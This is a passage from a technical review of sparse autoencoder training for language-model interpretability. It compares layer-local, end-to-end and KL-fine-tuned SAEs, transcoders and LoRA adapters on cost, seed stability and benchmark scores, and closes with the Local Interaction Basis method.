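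The jointly trained transcoders worked well only on the kind of activations they were trained on. Those trained on the original activations reached a gap as low as 0.18 nats, but it rose to between 2.9 and 3.5 when they read altered ones. Those trained on altered activations got down to 0.32, which rose to between 1.6 and 2.2 on the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Unfamiliar inputs probably explain some of the damage but not all of it, because transcoders trained one at a time had also seen only original activations, and inserting four of those together gave a gap of only 0.56 to 0.99. The result does not transfer directly to a single SAE, which has no other dictionary's errors to compensate for, but it shows that a low KL can come from something other than a faithful copy.

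### Latents that change with the random seed

Braun and colleagues retrained each kind of SAE with a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the text samples. L0 and cross-entropy barely changed for any of them. The local and downstream SAEs also learned similar latents the second time, but the purely end-to-end SAE learned quite different ones.

The earlier two-direction example, in which only v affects the output, suggests a reason, though no one has measured this. Suppose one training run produces a latent pointing along v + 3u and another produces one along v − 3u. Both write the same amount along v, so they have the same effect on the output and the same KL. But their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they would look unrelated if we compared only their directions. The local loss would constrain the u component, because it penalizes an error along u as much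 as an error along v. Without that constraint, near-duplicate latents within one dictionary could also look dissimilar, in which case the purely end-to-end SAE's low neighbor similarity would make it seem to split features less than it does.

The sparsity penalty limits this freedom somewhat. Braun's team fixed every latent's direction at unit length, so a latent tilted along v + 3u has to activate √10 times as strongly as one along v to write the same amount along v, which increases the L1 penalty. TopK SAEs don't penalize activation strength, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

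Some evidence suggests that an output loss alone only loosely constrains the reconstruction. Karvonen fine-tuned a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B on KL alone and on KL plus MSE. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the reconstruction error was much higher with KL alone.

Loosely constrained decoder directions can't fully explain why purely end-to-end SAEs differ so much between seeds. A reader who repeated the seed comparison on the team's SAEs mostly reproduced the result for decoder directions, then checked which tokens each latent fired on. For the purely end-to-end SAEs, the overlap in these tokens between seeds was also much lower. Two latents that differ only along u could still fire on exactly the same tokens, so the dictionaries must also divide up the text differently. Apparently, several ways of dividing it can produce nearly the same output.

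Transcoders also show this instability. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each transcoder latent with its most similar counterpart in a transcoder trained with a different seed. With local training, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for transcoders that write to one layer and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders, which also write to later layers. With end-to-end training, the averages were 0.44 and 0.35.

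Local training is not reliably stable either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE, defined as a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Braun's team used, were more stable, and overlap fell as dictionaries grew. The stability of the local baseline on GPT-2 Small therefore depends partly on the model and the architecture.

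How much the instability matters depends on which latents change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 local TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. Most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often, and removing four times as many of them as stable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents also spanned roughly the same subspace in every run. This is what one would expect if the SAEs learned different axes for the same subspace, since any two independent directions in a plane can describe every point in it.

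It is an open question whether the same holds for end-to-end dictionaries. The answer would matter because the latents that change in these dictionaries might include ones with a large effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement between seeds, and suspect that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. That seems right, but a researcher who claims that a model uses a particular feature still has to explain why another training run did not find it.

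### What the downstream terms change

The downstream loss penalizes the altered model at every layer where its activations differ from the original's, even if it produces the same output. It also penalizes errors along u. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an error along u at layer 6 carries forward into layer 7 and beyond unless a later layer cancels it, so it adds to the loss even if the output never depends on u.

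In the later layers of GPT-2 Small, the downstream SAE's reconstruction errors were extremely similar to the local SAE's, and it lost little or none of the end-to-end SAE's advantage in cross-entropy. Its latents were also closer to the local SAE's, though a separate group of them pointed in very different directions.

The drawback, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge, is that squared error comes back into the loss and puts some pressure on the dictionary to represent things the model doesn't use. The balance depends on β, which they set to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, without much tuning.

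The unimportant direction that the downstream SAE left out is a real counterpart of u. Activations at layer 10 vary most along this direction, which mainly separates the first token of a text from all the others. The downstream SAE reproduced the component along it almost perfectly at the first position (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). To test whether this mattered, the team replaced the component at the later positions with values from other texts. The output KL was only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance. In a map of the two dictionaries, 593 of the local SAE's latents clustered in a region pointing away from this direction, compared with 2 of the downstream SAE's.

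### Goodhart's law

End-to-end training optimizes something very close to the cross-entropy gap, which researchers had used to judge SAEs. This raises the concern, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so performance explained is the right thing to optimize.

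The reply is a good defense of matching the model's output as a training target, but a weaker defense of using the output gap as a measure, because after such training a small gap is weaker evidence that the latents are the ones the model uses. The transcoders that failed under a change of conditions had excellent scores in the setting that matched their training. Detecting such failures requires checks outside the loss, and those checks have given less favorable results. Lee and Heimersheim found that purely end-to-end latents move the output less than local ones. Local latents also had more influence than downstream latents over short distances, but the difference shrank as the pushes got longer. Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs matched others on cross-entropy but scored lower on several benchmark tasks, and suggests that they may have learned fundamentally different features. He also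 points out that features closer to the model's own computation might be harder to interpret with current metrics, so a low score doesn't settle which dictionary is more faithful.

### Gradients without an output loss

*Features that Make a Difference* motivates its g-SAEs, which keep reconstruction error as their loss, with an experiment on random perturbations. The effect of a perturbation on the model's predictions varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The size of a perturbation predicted its effect poorly, while a first-order estimate from the gradient did better, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

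Where a TopK SAE ranks latents by their strengths zᵢ, a g-SAE uses a different score:

scoreᵢ = zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·g|)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, g is the gradient of the next-token loss at the true activation, and β is a constant unrelated to the one in the downstream loss. The product zᵢ|dᵢ·g| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. Only the selected latents take part in the reconstruction and receive updates, so the dictionary shifts toward influential directions. The paper sets β to 100,000. Since |dᵢ·g| averaged between 0.00002 and 0.00003 for the sampled latents, the gradient part of the score is typically two to three times as large as the strength alone.

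On GPT-2 Small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. The improvement over TopK held across the GPT-2 sizes tested. With 32 active latents, 34% of the g-SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE.

The largest difference was in steering. Adding a g-SAE latent's direction to an activation raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent over five times as much as adding a TopK latent's direction did, and it affected other tokens less. The strongest latents in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, and the g-SAE's average was higher because fewer of its latents had no effect. This counts against the worry that the method had merely found directions with an unnatural influence on the output.

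The method chooses latents using the gradient of the loss on the token that actually follows, so the choice depends on text the model has not yet seen. Taking the absolute value limits this leak by discarding whether a latent helps or hurts the prediction, but the leak could still account for some of the small improvement in loss. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. As the paper notes, a model's response may be flat near an activation and steep further out, so an important latent could get a low score.

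### Larger models

The evidence from models larger than GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, is thinner and more mixed. Karvonen repeated end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B, using TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens of text. His loss added the KL to the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so it matches neither of Braun's end-to-end losses exactly. With 160 active latents, training on MSE alone did as well or slightly better. Karvonen speculates that MSE is easier to optimize and is good enough when many latents can fire. Both methods used unshuffled data because the KL needs whole sequences. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to local training, which normally shuffles activations from many documents together.

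On GPT-2 Small, which has a much smaller residual stream, the end-to-end advantage lasted up to an L0 of 300. The studies differ in architecture, loss and model, so it isn't clear which difference made the advantage disappear. The 45% figure may not carry over to models of current size.

Work on transcoders gives some further support for training against the output. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on KL can improve transcoders inserted into SmolLM2, a family of small open models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports the effect of removing a "bridging loss", a training term that helps the adapters' outputs work with the model's later computation. Without it, the reconstruction error at each layer stayed very low but the output KL rose, most of all when the adapters replaced the model's final layers.

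## Adding a short output-based phase to local training, and what it costs

End-to-end training is not widely used, largely because it takes much more compute than local training. An option that takes less compute is to train on reconstruction error for nearly the whole run and add the output loss only at the end. Karvonen found that a final phase of 25 million tokens usually closed as much of the cross-entropy gap as end-to-end training from the start.

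### Why end-to-end training is expensive

Local training uses the language model only to produce activations. A researcher can run the model once over the training text, stop at the layer of interest and store the activations. These can then be used to train any number of SAEs, and shuffling them mixes tokens from many documents in each batch.

With an end-to-end loss, both the original model and the altered model have to run to their final layers for every batch. The original model's run supplies the target probabilities, and a backward pass through the altered model carries the gradient back to the SAE. The altered run can't be computed in advance because it depends on the SAE's current weights. Each batch also has to contain whole sequences, because attention in the later layers reads from earlier tokens.

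Karvonen works out a worst case for six SAEs at a model's middle layer. Two forward passes and one backward pass take about four times as much compute as a single forward pass, on the usual assumption that a backward pass takes as much as two forward passes. Running the whole model instead of stopping halfway doubles the compute, and not sharing activations among the six SAEs multiplies it by six. Running the language model therefore takes 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much compute. This multiplier does not apply to training the SAEs themselves.

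A careful implementation should bring the factor of 48 down considerably. The altered run can start at the SAE, because the layers before it are unchanged, and the backward pass can stop there. With the model's weights frozen, a full backward pass also takes only about as much compute as a forward pass, since roughly half of its usual work goes into gradients for the weights. Six SAEs trained side by side could share the original model's run. If a full forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, each SAE would then add ½ for its altered run and ½ for its backward pass. All six would take 1 + 6 × (½ + ½) = 7 units per batch, which is 14 times the ½ unit that local training takes.

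The measured differences are smaller still, at least for a single SAE. The slowdown of 2 to 3.5 times that Braun and colleagues saw on GPT-2 Small comes from these training times on one GPU:

| SAE before layer | Local | Purely end-to-end | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min |

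The slowdown shrinks with depth because an SAE near the end of the model has fewer layers after it. The downstream loss adds at most eight minutes, since the altered run computes the later activations anyway. Local training times rise with depth, which suggests that these runs computed activations as they went instead of reading them from storage. If so, the comparison leaves out the time a researcher could save by reusing stored activations.

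### Fine-tuning on the last 25 million tokens

Karvonen first trains the SAE on MSE as usual, then switches to a combined loss:

loss = ½(MSE + α·KL), where α = MSE / KL

He recalculates α for every batch. The MSE was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as the KL, depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalized the activations, so a fixed weight would need separate tuning for each combination. He has to treat α as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise α·KL would equal the MSE and the KL would have no influence on training.

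With this weighting, the combined loss always has the same value as the MSE, so a sparsity penalty chosen for local training should keep its relative strength. But the L0 of ReLU SAEs still drifted, so Karvonen added a rule that raises or lowers the penalty by 0.1% per step to hold L0 near its target.

Giving the two terms equal loss values is sensible, though it does not guarantee equal gradients. For small errors, both terms are quadratic in the error, so shrinking the whole error by 1% lowers each by about 2%. They differ only in which parts of the error they penalize most.

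Karvonen's main comparison was between fine-tuned and end-to-end SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The fine-tuned SAEs used the combined loss for only the last 5% of their 500 million tokens, while the end-to-end SAEs used it throughout. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, fine-tuning matched or beat end-to-end training in about half the wall-clock time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not converged, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer phase or a different learning rate. On Pythia-160M, a smaller SAE did slightly better with fine-tuning than with end-to-end training. Overall, adding the short phase to local training reduced the cross-entropy gap by 20% to 50%.

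It is less clear that the MSE term is necessary. Karvonen writes that the mixture works better than KL alone, but in his comparison the mixture improved the reconstruction and not the validation loss. A researcher who cares only about the model's output could apparently drop the MSE term. There is more reason to keep it if the latents are meant to describe the activations at that layer.

Most of the improvement may come from changing what the latents add to the reconstruction rather than when they fire. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning rotated the decoder's weights more than the encoder's. *ScopeSAE* fine-tuned only the decoder, also on a mixture of MSE and KL, and cut the KL by 80%. Its SAE selects a layer for each token, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary SAEs.

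### A budget for 500 million tokens

For a rough budget, count one unit for each token of local training and four for each token of end-to-end training.

| Training | Calculation | Cost (million units) |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 500 × 1 | 500 |
| Local, with the last 5% fine-tuned on the output | 475 × 1 + 25 × 4 | 575 |
| End-to-end throughout | 500 × 4 | 2,000 |

By this count, local training with fine-tuning takes 15% more compute than local training alone and 71% less than end-to-end training. Karvonen measured a saving of only about 50% over end-to-end training.

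Part of the difference comes from the SAE itself, which takes the same compute to train under either loss. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* estimates the compute for local training as 2ND + 6PD arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in the language model, P the number in the dictionary and D the number of tokens. For Karvonen's Gemma SAEs, N is about 2.6 billion and P about 0.3 billion, so the language model accounts for roughly three quarters of the total. If only the language model's compute quadruples, the predicted saving falls from 71% to 66%.

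The factor of four is also too high if the altered run and the backward pass cover only the layers after the SAE. For an SAE in the middle of the model, these shorter passes lower the factor to about two and the predicted saving to 40%. The measured saving of 50% lies between this estimate and the one based on a factor of four.

Reusing activations reduces compute much more. In Karvonen's example with six SAEs, stopping halfway and sharing the activations reduces the compute per local token to 1/12 of a unit. The local phase then uses about 40 million units per SAE and fine-tuning uses 100 million, for a total of 140 million, or 93% less than end-to-end training. This agrees with Karvonen's remark that the savings can easily exceed 90%. The short fine-tuning phase now uses most of the compute for running the language model, even though it covers only 5% of the tokens.

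The local phase could perhaps be much shorter. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B trained on different amounts of text. One trained on 5 million tokens recovered 98.4% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 98.9% at a similar L0. Loss recovered is a forgiving scale, so it is better to compare the unrecovered loss, which fell from 1.6% to 1.1%. A hundred times as much data closed about a third of the gap, within the range that Karvonen achieved with 25 million tokens of fine-tuning on other models. A smaller gap isn't the only reason to train for longer, however, and according to the paper's subtitle, functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

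### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Chen and colleagues reduce the gap by freezing the SAE and changing the language model instead. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB. If W is d₁ × d₂, then A is d₁ × r and B is r × d₂, with r much smaller than d₁ or d₂. Training changes only A and B, and the adapters together have at most 3% as many parameters as the model. The loss is the KL divergence between the outputs of the adapted model with the SAE inserted and the original model without it.

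TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents, so adapters can go in every layer. In other SAEs that number can vary, and adapters before the SAE could change it, so Chen's team adapted only the layers after the SAE. With this setup, training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap for the Gemma Scope SAEs, though the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. The adapters were still improving when training ended.

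They also measured how long each method took to reach a given cross-entropy loss with the SAE inserted. For this comparison they trained their own TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, and their end-to-end SAEs were trained on the KL divergence alone.

| Model | Loss reached (nats) | Local SAE with adapters | Local SAE | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 h | 59 h | 37 h |
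| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 h | not reached | 243 h |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55 | 107 h | not reached | not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 h | not reached | 96 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 h | not reached | 156 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | not reached | 213 h |

Adapting the model was 3 to 20 times as fast as end-to-end training on Gemma and 2 to 10 times as fast on Llama. Chen's team adapted a checkpoint after every 10% of local training, and the 12-hour figure appears twice probably because the first checkpoint was already good enough for both targets. If so, an SAE with a tenth of the usual local training matched, after adaptation, an end-to-end SAE trained for ten days.

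On Llama, though, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model. Chen and colleagues say that their end-to-end SAEs may not have converged even after more than a week, and that they did not tune the learning rate, so these speedups may be too high. On Gemma, end-to-end training reached a loss of 2.60 in 37 hours and local training took 59, so local training is not always the faster way to reach a given loss.

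Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were used at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With three, they lowered it from 3.55 to 2.45, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters.

A researcher who adds adapters is no longer studying the original model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unacceptable for some applications. But they argue that inserting an SAE already alters the model, and that the adapters bring its output closer to the original's. They also checked whether the adapters change how the later layers compute the output. The activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them.

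The adapters change the model's behavior even when no SAE is present. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 50.0% for Gemma-2-2B and fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for Gemma-2-9B, with standard errors of about 0.4 points. These changes are small, and Chen's team reasonably concludes that adaptation does little harm to general ability. They matter more for claims about how the model works, because a circuit found in the adapted model may run through the adapters. The risk is probably greater with several SAEs, where adapters could learn to cancel particular errors, much as the jointly trained transcoders compensated for one another. Chen and colleagues have not shown that their method leads to more faithful circuits.

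Fine-tuning the SAE avoids the problem. In Karvonen's tests on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 80 active latents, it also closed slightly more of the gap than adapters in every layer, given the same 25 million tokens. Adapters in only the layers after the SAE did much worse.

### An easily corrected error

The benefits of these methods mostly overlap, even though the methods change different things. Karvonen placed a small linear correction, and separately a small MLP, between the SAE and the rest of the model. Each gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, but adding them to a fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further improvement.

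The corrections can also be small. Fine-tuning the SAE through rank-2 adapters, which have about 0.1% as many parameters as the SAE, gave more than half of the full benefit. Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. Karvonen concludes that locally trained SAEs probably share a source of error that many methods can easily remove.

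Neither paper identifies the error, but part of it might be that the reconstructions have too small a norm. Minimizing MSE makes a reconstruction's norm smaller than the activation's on average, because the best guess for whatever the latents can't represent is its mean. Later layers then receive too weak a signal along some directions, and a low-rank correction could strengthen the ones that matter most to the output. Checking which directions the rank-2 adapters change would be an easy way to test this guess.

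The overlap could also arise because each method reaches the limit of what any small correction can do while roughly the same latents fire on each token. The methods would then be removing the limited amount of error that is easy to fix, rather than a single error they share.

In either case, most of the gap usually remains, since a reduction of 20% to 50% leaves at least half of it, and end-to-end training did no better at most of the sparsity levels Karvonen tried. On Gemma-2-2B, most of the damage seems to come from describing each activation with so few latents, and changing the objective doesn't remove it. Braun's results on GPT-2 Small were more favorable to end-to-end training.

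### Mixed benchmark scores

A smaller gap would be a poor bargain if it made the latents less useful. Karvonen and Chen's team both ran SAEBench, which includes the probing and causal editing tests used on the randomized SAEs (the causal editing test is called RAVEL). Three of its other tests matter here:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two concepts coincide, such as profession and gender, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
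- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks that the probe for that class suffers while the probes for other classes do not.
- Absorption measures how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role. A latent for elephants might also encode "gray", for example, so that the latent for gray things stays silent on elephants.

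| Method | Better than local training | Worse than local training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs | Probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| Fine-tuned TopK SAEs | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |
| End-to-end SAEs | | RAVEL, absorption, TPP, SCR |
| Adapted model | SCR, TPP, probing | Automated interpretability, absorption (both very slightly) |

The changes for fine-tuned TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent. Fine-tuning modestly lowered SCR and TPP in the SAEs that Karvonen trained from scratch, but raised both in the TopK SAEs he took from the SAEBench collection.

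Much of this table probably reflects problems with the benchmark. Chanin advises researchers to stop using two of the metrics, SCR and TPP. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also reran each test on a fixed SAE to see how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than Chen's improvement of 0.028 (from 0.732 to 0.760). The threshold comes from a different SAE, but the improvement is at best borderline.

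Without SCR and TPP, the main evidence against end-to-end training is the lower RAVEL and absorption scores. Chanin did not audit absorption, but found RAVEL's disentanglement score to be among the most repeatable in the audit, so a clear drop in it is harder to dismiss. That score combines changing the intended fact with leaving others unchanged.

Karvonen suggests that the lower scores might come from unshuffled data, which makes tokens in the same batch correlated, and that much larger batches might help. His own results make this explanation unlikely. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 sequences during fine-tuning did not significantly change the scores. The locally trained SAEs in the end-to-end comparison also saw the same unshuffled text in the same order, so the order can't explain the difference unless it harms KL training in particular.

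His other suggestion, that end-to-end SAEs learn fundamentally different features, seems more plausible. The two-direction example shows how the same loss could lead to different dictionaries depending on where training starts. An untrained dictionary has an MSE of 10 and a KL of 0.5, so Karvonen's α is 20, which is above the threshold of 16 at which v becomes the better choice. A locally trained dictionary has already learned u, which gives an MSE of 1 and a KL of 0.5. Its α is only 2, so fine-tuning keeps u. The example exaggerates the effect, because real fine-tuned SAEs reach about the same loss as end-to-end ones. But they may still keep most of the latents learned in local training, which would explain why their benchmark scores change less.

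Karvonen offers two possible explanations for the difference between ReLU and TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs start with a larger gap, so they have more to gain from fine-tuning. The L1 penalty also makes their latents fire too weakly, which may lead the SAEs to learn less faithful features, and the KL loss could correct some of this.

### What recent releases do

Large public collections of SAEs still rely on local training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the collection that Google released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. They trained the whole collection on MSE and then fine-tuned "a select few" SAEs and transcoders on the output, with this loss:

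loss = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β)

Here α is the same ratio as in Karvonen's method, and β sets the weight of the KL relative to the MSE. The formula is identical to Karvonen's when β = 1 and is ordinary local training when β = 0. The report gives no separate results for the fine-tuned dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the method works as well at 27 billion parameters as at 2 billion.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), released the following May, covers seven Qwen models. The Qwen team trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer to reconstruct the residual stream, and describes no output-based phase. Alibaba Cloud says the training data was 500 million tokens, the same as in the budget above.

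The figure of 15% extra compute per SAE assumes a separate run of the language model for each one, but in a collection like this, one run can supply activations for every layer. The Qwen3.5-27B collection has 128 SAEs, covering 64 layers at two sparsity levels. Fine-tuning each of them on 25 million tokens, at four units of compute per token, would take 12.8 billion units in total, compared with 0.5 billion for a single run of the model over all 500 million tokens.

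Training the dictionaries takes far more compute than that single run, so the relative increase is smaller. Even so, by the formula from *Transcoder Adapters*, fine-tuning all 128 SAEs would multiply the project's total compute by roughly 1.5 to 3, depending on how efficiently the passes are implemented. For anyone releasing SAEs at every layer, it makes sense to fine-tune only those that people are likely to insert into the model.

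## Choosing features by their effect on the next layer

Choosing features by how much they change the next layer is a compromise between layer-local and end-to-end objectives. It needs derivatives through only one layer, but it can favor features that later layers ignore. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) reduces that risk by starting at the output and working backwards, so that each layer's feature scores depend on the scores of the layer after it. The method had some success on small networks but did not make language models easier to interpret. Later work applies similar objectives to sparse dictionaries.

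### Building the basis

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a new set of axes for the activations at each layer. It has at most as many directions as the activation has coordinates, so it assumes that the network does not use superposition. Nothing is trained by gradient descent. At each layer, the method goes through four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and rotate the rest onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance.
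2. Drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of one. This is known as whitening.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian from the whitened activation to the next layer's LIB features. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they move the next layer over the whole dataset.
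4. Rotate onto the singular vectors, drop those with almost no effect, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

In symbols:

f̃ = D^(−1/2) U (f − μ)

M = E[J̃ᵀJ̃] = VᵀΛV

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V f̃

Here f is the activation, μ its mean, U the rotation onto the principal components and D their variances. J̃ is the Jacobian from step 3, and Λ holds the squared singular values. Because of the whitening, a direction scores highly if moving one standard deviation along it changes the next layer a lot.

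The idea comes from *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which aims to describe a network without the weights it doesn't use. A weight has no effect if it reads from a direction along which activations never vary, which LIB drops in step 2, or if it writes to a direction that later layers ignore, which LIB drops in step 4.

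The rotation in step 4 should also make interactions between layers sparser. If the layers are linear, each feature affects exactly one feature in the next layer. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian varies with the input, so no single rotation can do this for every input. The team has not proved that its choice of rotation gives the sparsest interactions.

### How importance passes backwards

The Jacobian in step 3 maps to the next layer's rescaled features, so the method has to process the next layer first. It starts at the final layer, where it only centers and rotates the activations.

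Substituting the steps into one another shows what the recursion computes. Let eᵀSe be the importance of a small change e at some layer. Apart from the dropped directions, the whitening cancels out, which leaves:

S(this layer) = E[Jᵀ S(next layer) J], with S = I at the final layer

J is now the ordinary Jacobian between the two layers. The formula resembles the sensitivity matrix H = JᵀFJ, with the identity in place of the Fisher matrix F. If the final layer holds the logits, LIB therefore gives a change in a very unlikely token's logit as much weight as an equal change in a likely token's logit, whereas KL divergence would give the unlikely token's change almost no weight.

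A small example shows why the recursion matters. Suppose the first layer has two uncorrelated activations, a and b, each with variance 1. The middle layer computes p = 3a and q = b, and the output is y = q, so p has no effect on the output.

| Direction in the first layer | Squared effect on the middle layer | Recursive score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

A score based only on the next layer would rank a first. The recursive method starts at the middle layer, where q scores 1 and p scores 0 because the output does not depend on it. At the first layer, a then scores 3² × 0 = 0 and b scores 1² × 1 = 1. If p had a weight of 0.1 in the output, a would score 0.3² = 0.09. Ranking by principal components leads to a similar mistake at the middle layer, where p comes first because its variance is 9.

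### Interaction graphs and edge ablation

The LIB features from every layer are the nodes of an interaction graph, and edges connect features in adjacent layers. The size of an edge comes from integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages a derivative while scaling the activation up from zero. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the derivative only at the full activation, which they found to be a good approximation. They took the root mean square over the dataset because positive and negative effects would cancel in a plain average.

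Edge ablation tests how many of these connections the network needs. To cut the edge from feature j to feature i, the team computes the next layer twice, once normally and once with j set to zero. It takes i from the run without j and all other features from the normal run, then passes the result through the rest of the network. The team ranks the edges by a local measure, then searches for how many of the largest must stay for the network's final output to remain nearly as accurate.

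### Tests against principal components

The first test used one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks solve this task using sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly which features to expect. The team trained five models from different random seeds and inspected the first 25 features in each model's middle layer, between attention and the MLP. They counted a feature as irrelevant if it had incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

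They found about 14 irrelevant features with principal components and 3 with LIB, out of 125 features for each method, though the appendix lists 15 for principal components. They call this a rough measure and expect some false positives. The ordering also favors LIB, which sorts features by their effect on later layers, so an irrelevant direction is likely to fall outside the first 25 even if LIB keeps it.

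Other results on modular addition were mixed. LIB needed fewer edges across attention in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were more likely to represent a single frequency in only one model. An algorithm for finding groups of closely connected features separated the main frequencies in one hand-picked model but was unreliable in the others.

LIB did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and LIB needed fewer edges than principal components did between every pair of layers in all five models. In the model reported in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Two layers of 60 features have 3,600 possible edges, so the graph is very sparse. But the networks were only 47% to 48% accurate, compared with about 41% for logistic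 regression on the pixels, so they may not have had much structure to find.

LIB also isolated a single direction that separates animals from vehicles, a distinction that principal components spread over several directions. When the team set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the intervention gives the network part of the answer, but the result shows that the network uses this direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

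LIB improved little on principal components in language models. In GPT-2 Small, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis while raising the loss by less than 0.1, and LIB's small advantage was noisy. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components gave very similar results, and most of the other directions the team examined had no clear meaning. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, LIB interactions were sparser at every attention and MLP layer, but the features were no easier to interpret.

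Apollo Research described *The Local Interaction Basis* as "mostly a negative result" in a post about the work. The team suspects the cause is the method's assumption that there is no superposition. If GPT-2 Small represents more than 768 features at a layer, no rotation can give each one its own axis, whether the rotation is chosen by its effect on the next layer or on the final output. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the next-layer objective.

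### The global variant

The team also tried a Global Interaction Basis, which was closer to the original proposal and uses the Jacobian to the final layer instead of the next one. They found similar results and kept the local version because it took less compute. Even the local version took about 24 hours of GPU time to compute Jacobians over 512,000 tokens on GPT-2 Small.

In a fully linear network the two versions give the same importance scores. They differ when the network is nonlinear, because the local version averages over inputs at every layer, while the global version follows each input to the end and averages once. Suppose a feature reaches the middle layer on half of all inputs, but can pass from there to the output only on the other half. The feature never affects the output, so the global version scores it 0, but the local version scores it ½ × ½ = ¼. If the two halves were the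 same inputs, the correct score would be ½, but the local version would still give ¼.

The published comparison could hardly have detected such errors. The appendix gives edge counts for a single modular addition model:

| Basis | Edges needed across attention | Edges needed across the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 133 | 82 |
| Global | 131 | 82 |

The last step in this model, from the residual stream to the logits, is linear. Its Jacobian is the same for every input, so averaging before or after this step gives the same result. By the formulas, the two versions should agree exactly at the middle layer and the layer after the MLP, which would explain why both need 82 edges there. They can differ only at the first layer, so the test effectively compares the two objectives at one layer of one small network.

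The team also ran the global version on TinyStories-1M, which would be a better test because it has eight layers, but they report only, in the appendix, that the results were similar. Neither experiment shows that a next-layer objective can adequately replace an output-based one in a deep model. Choosing the local version was still reasonable, since it needs less compute and there was no sign that the global one was better.

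### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

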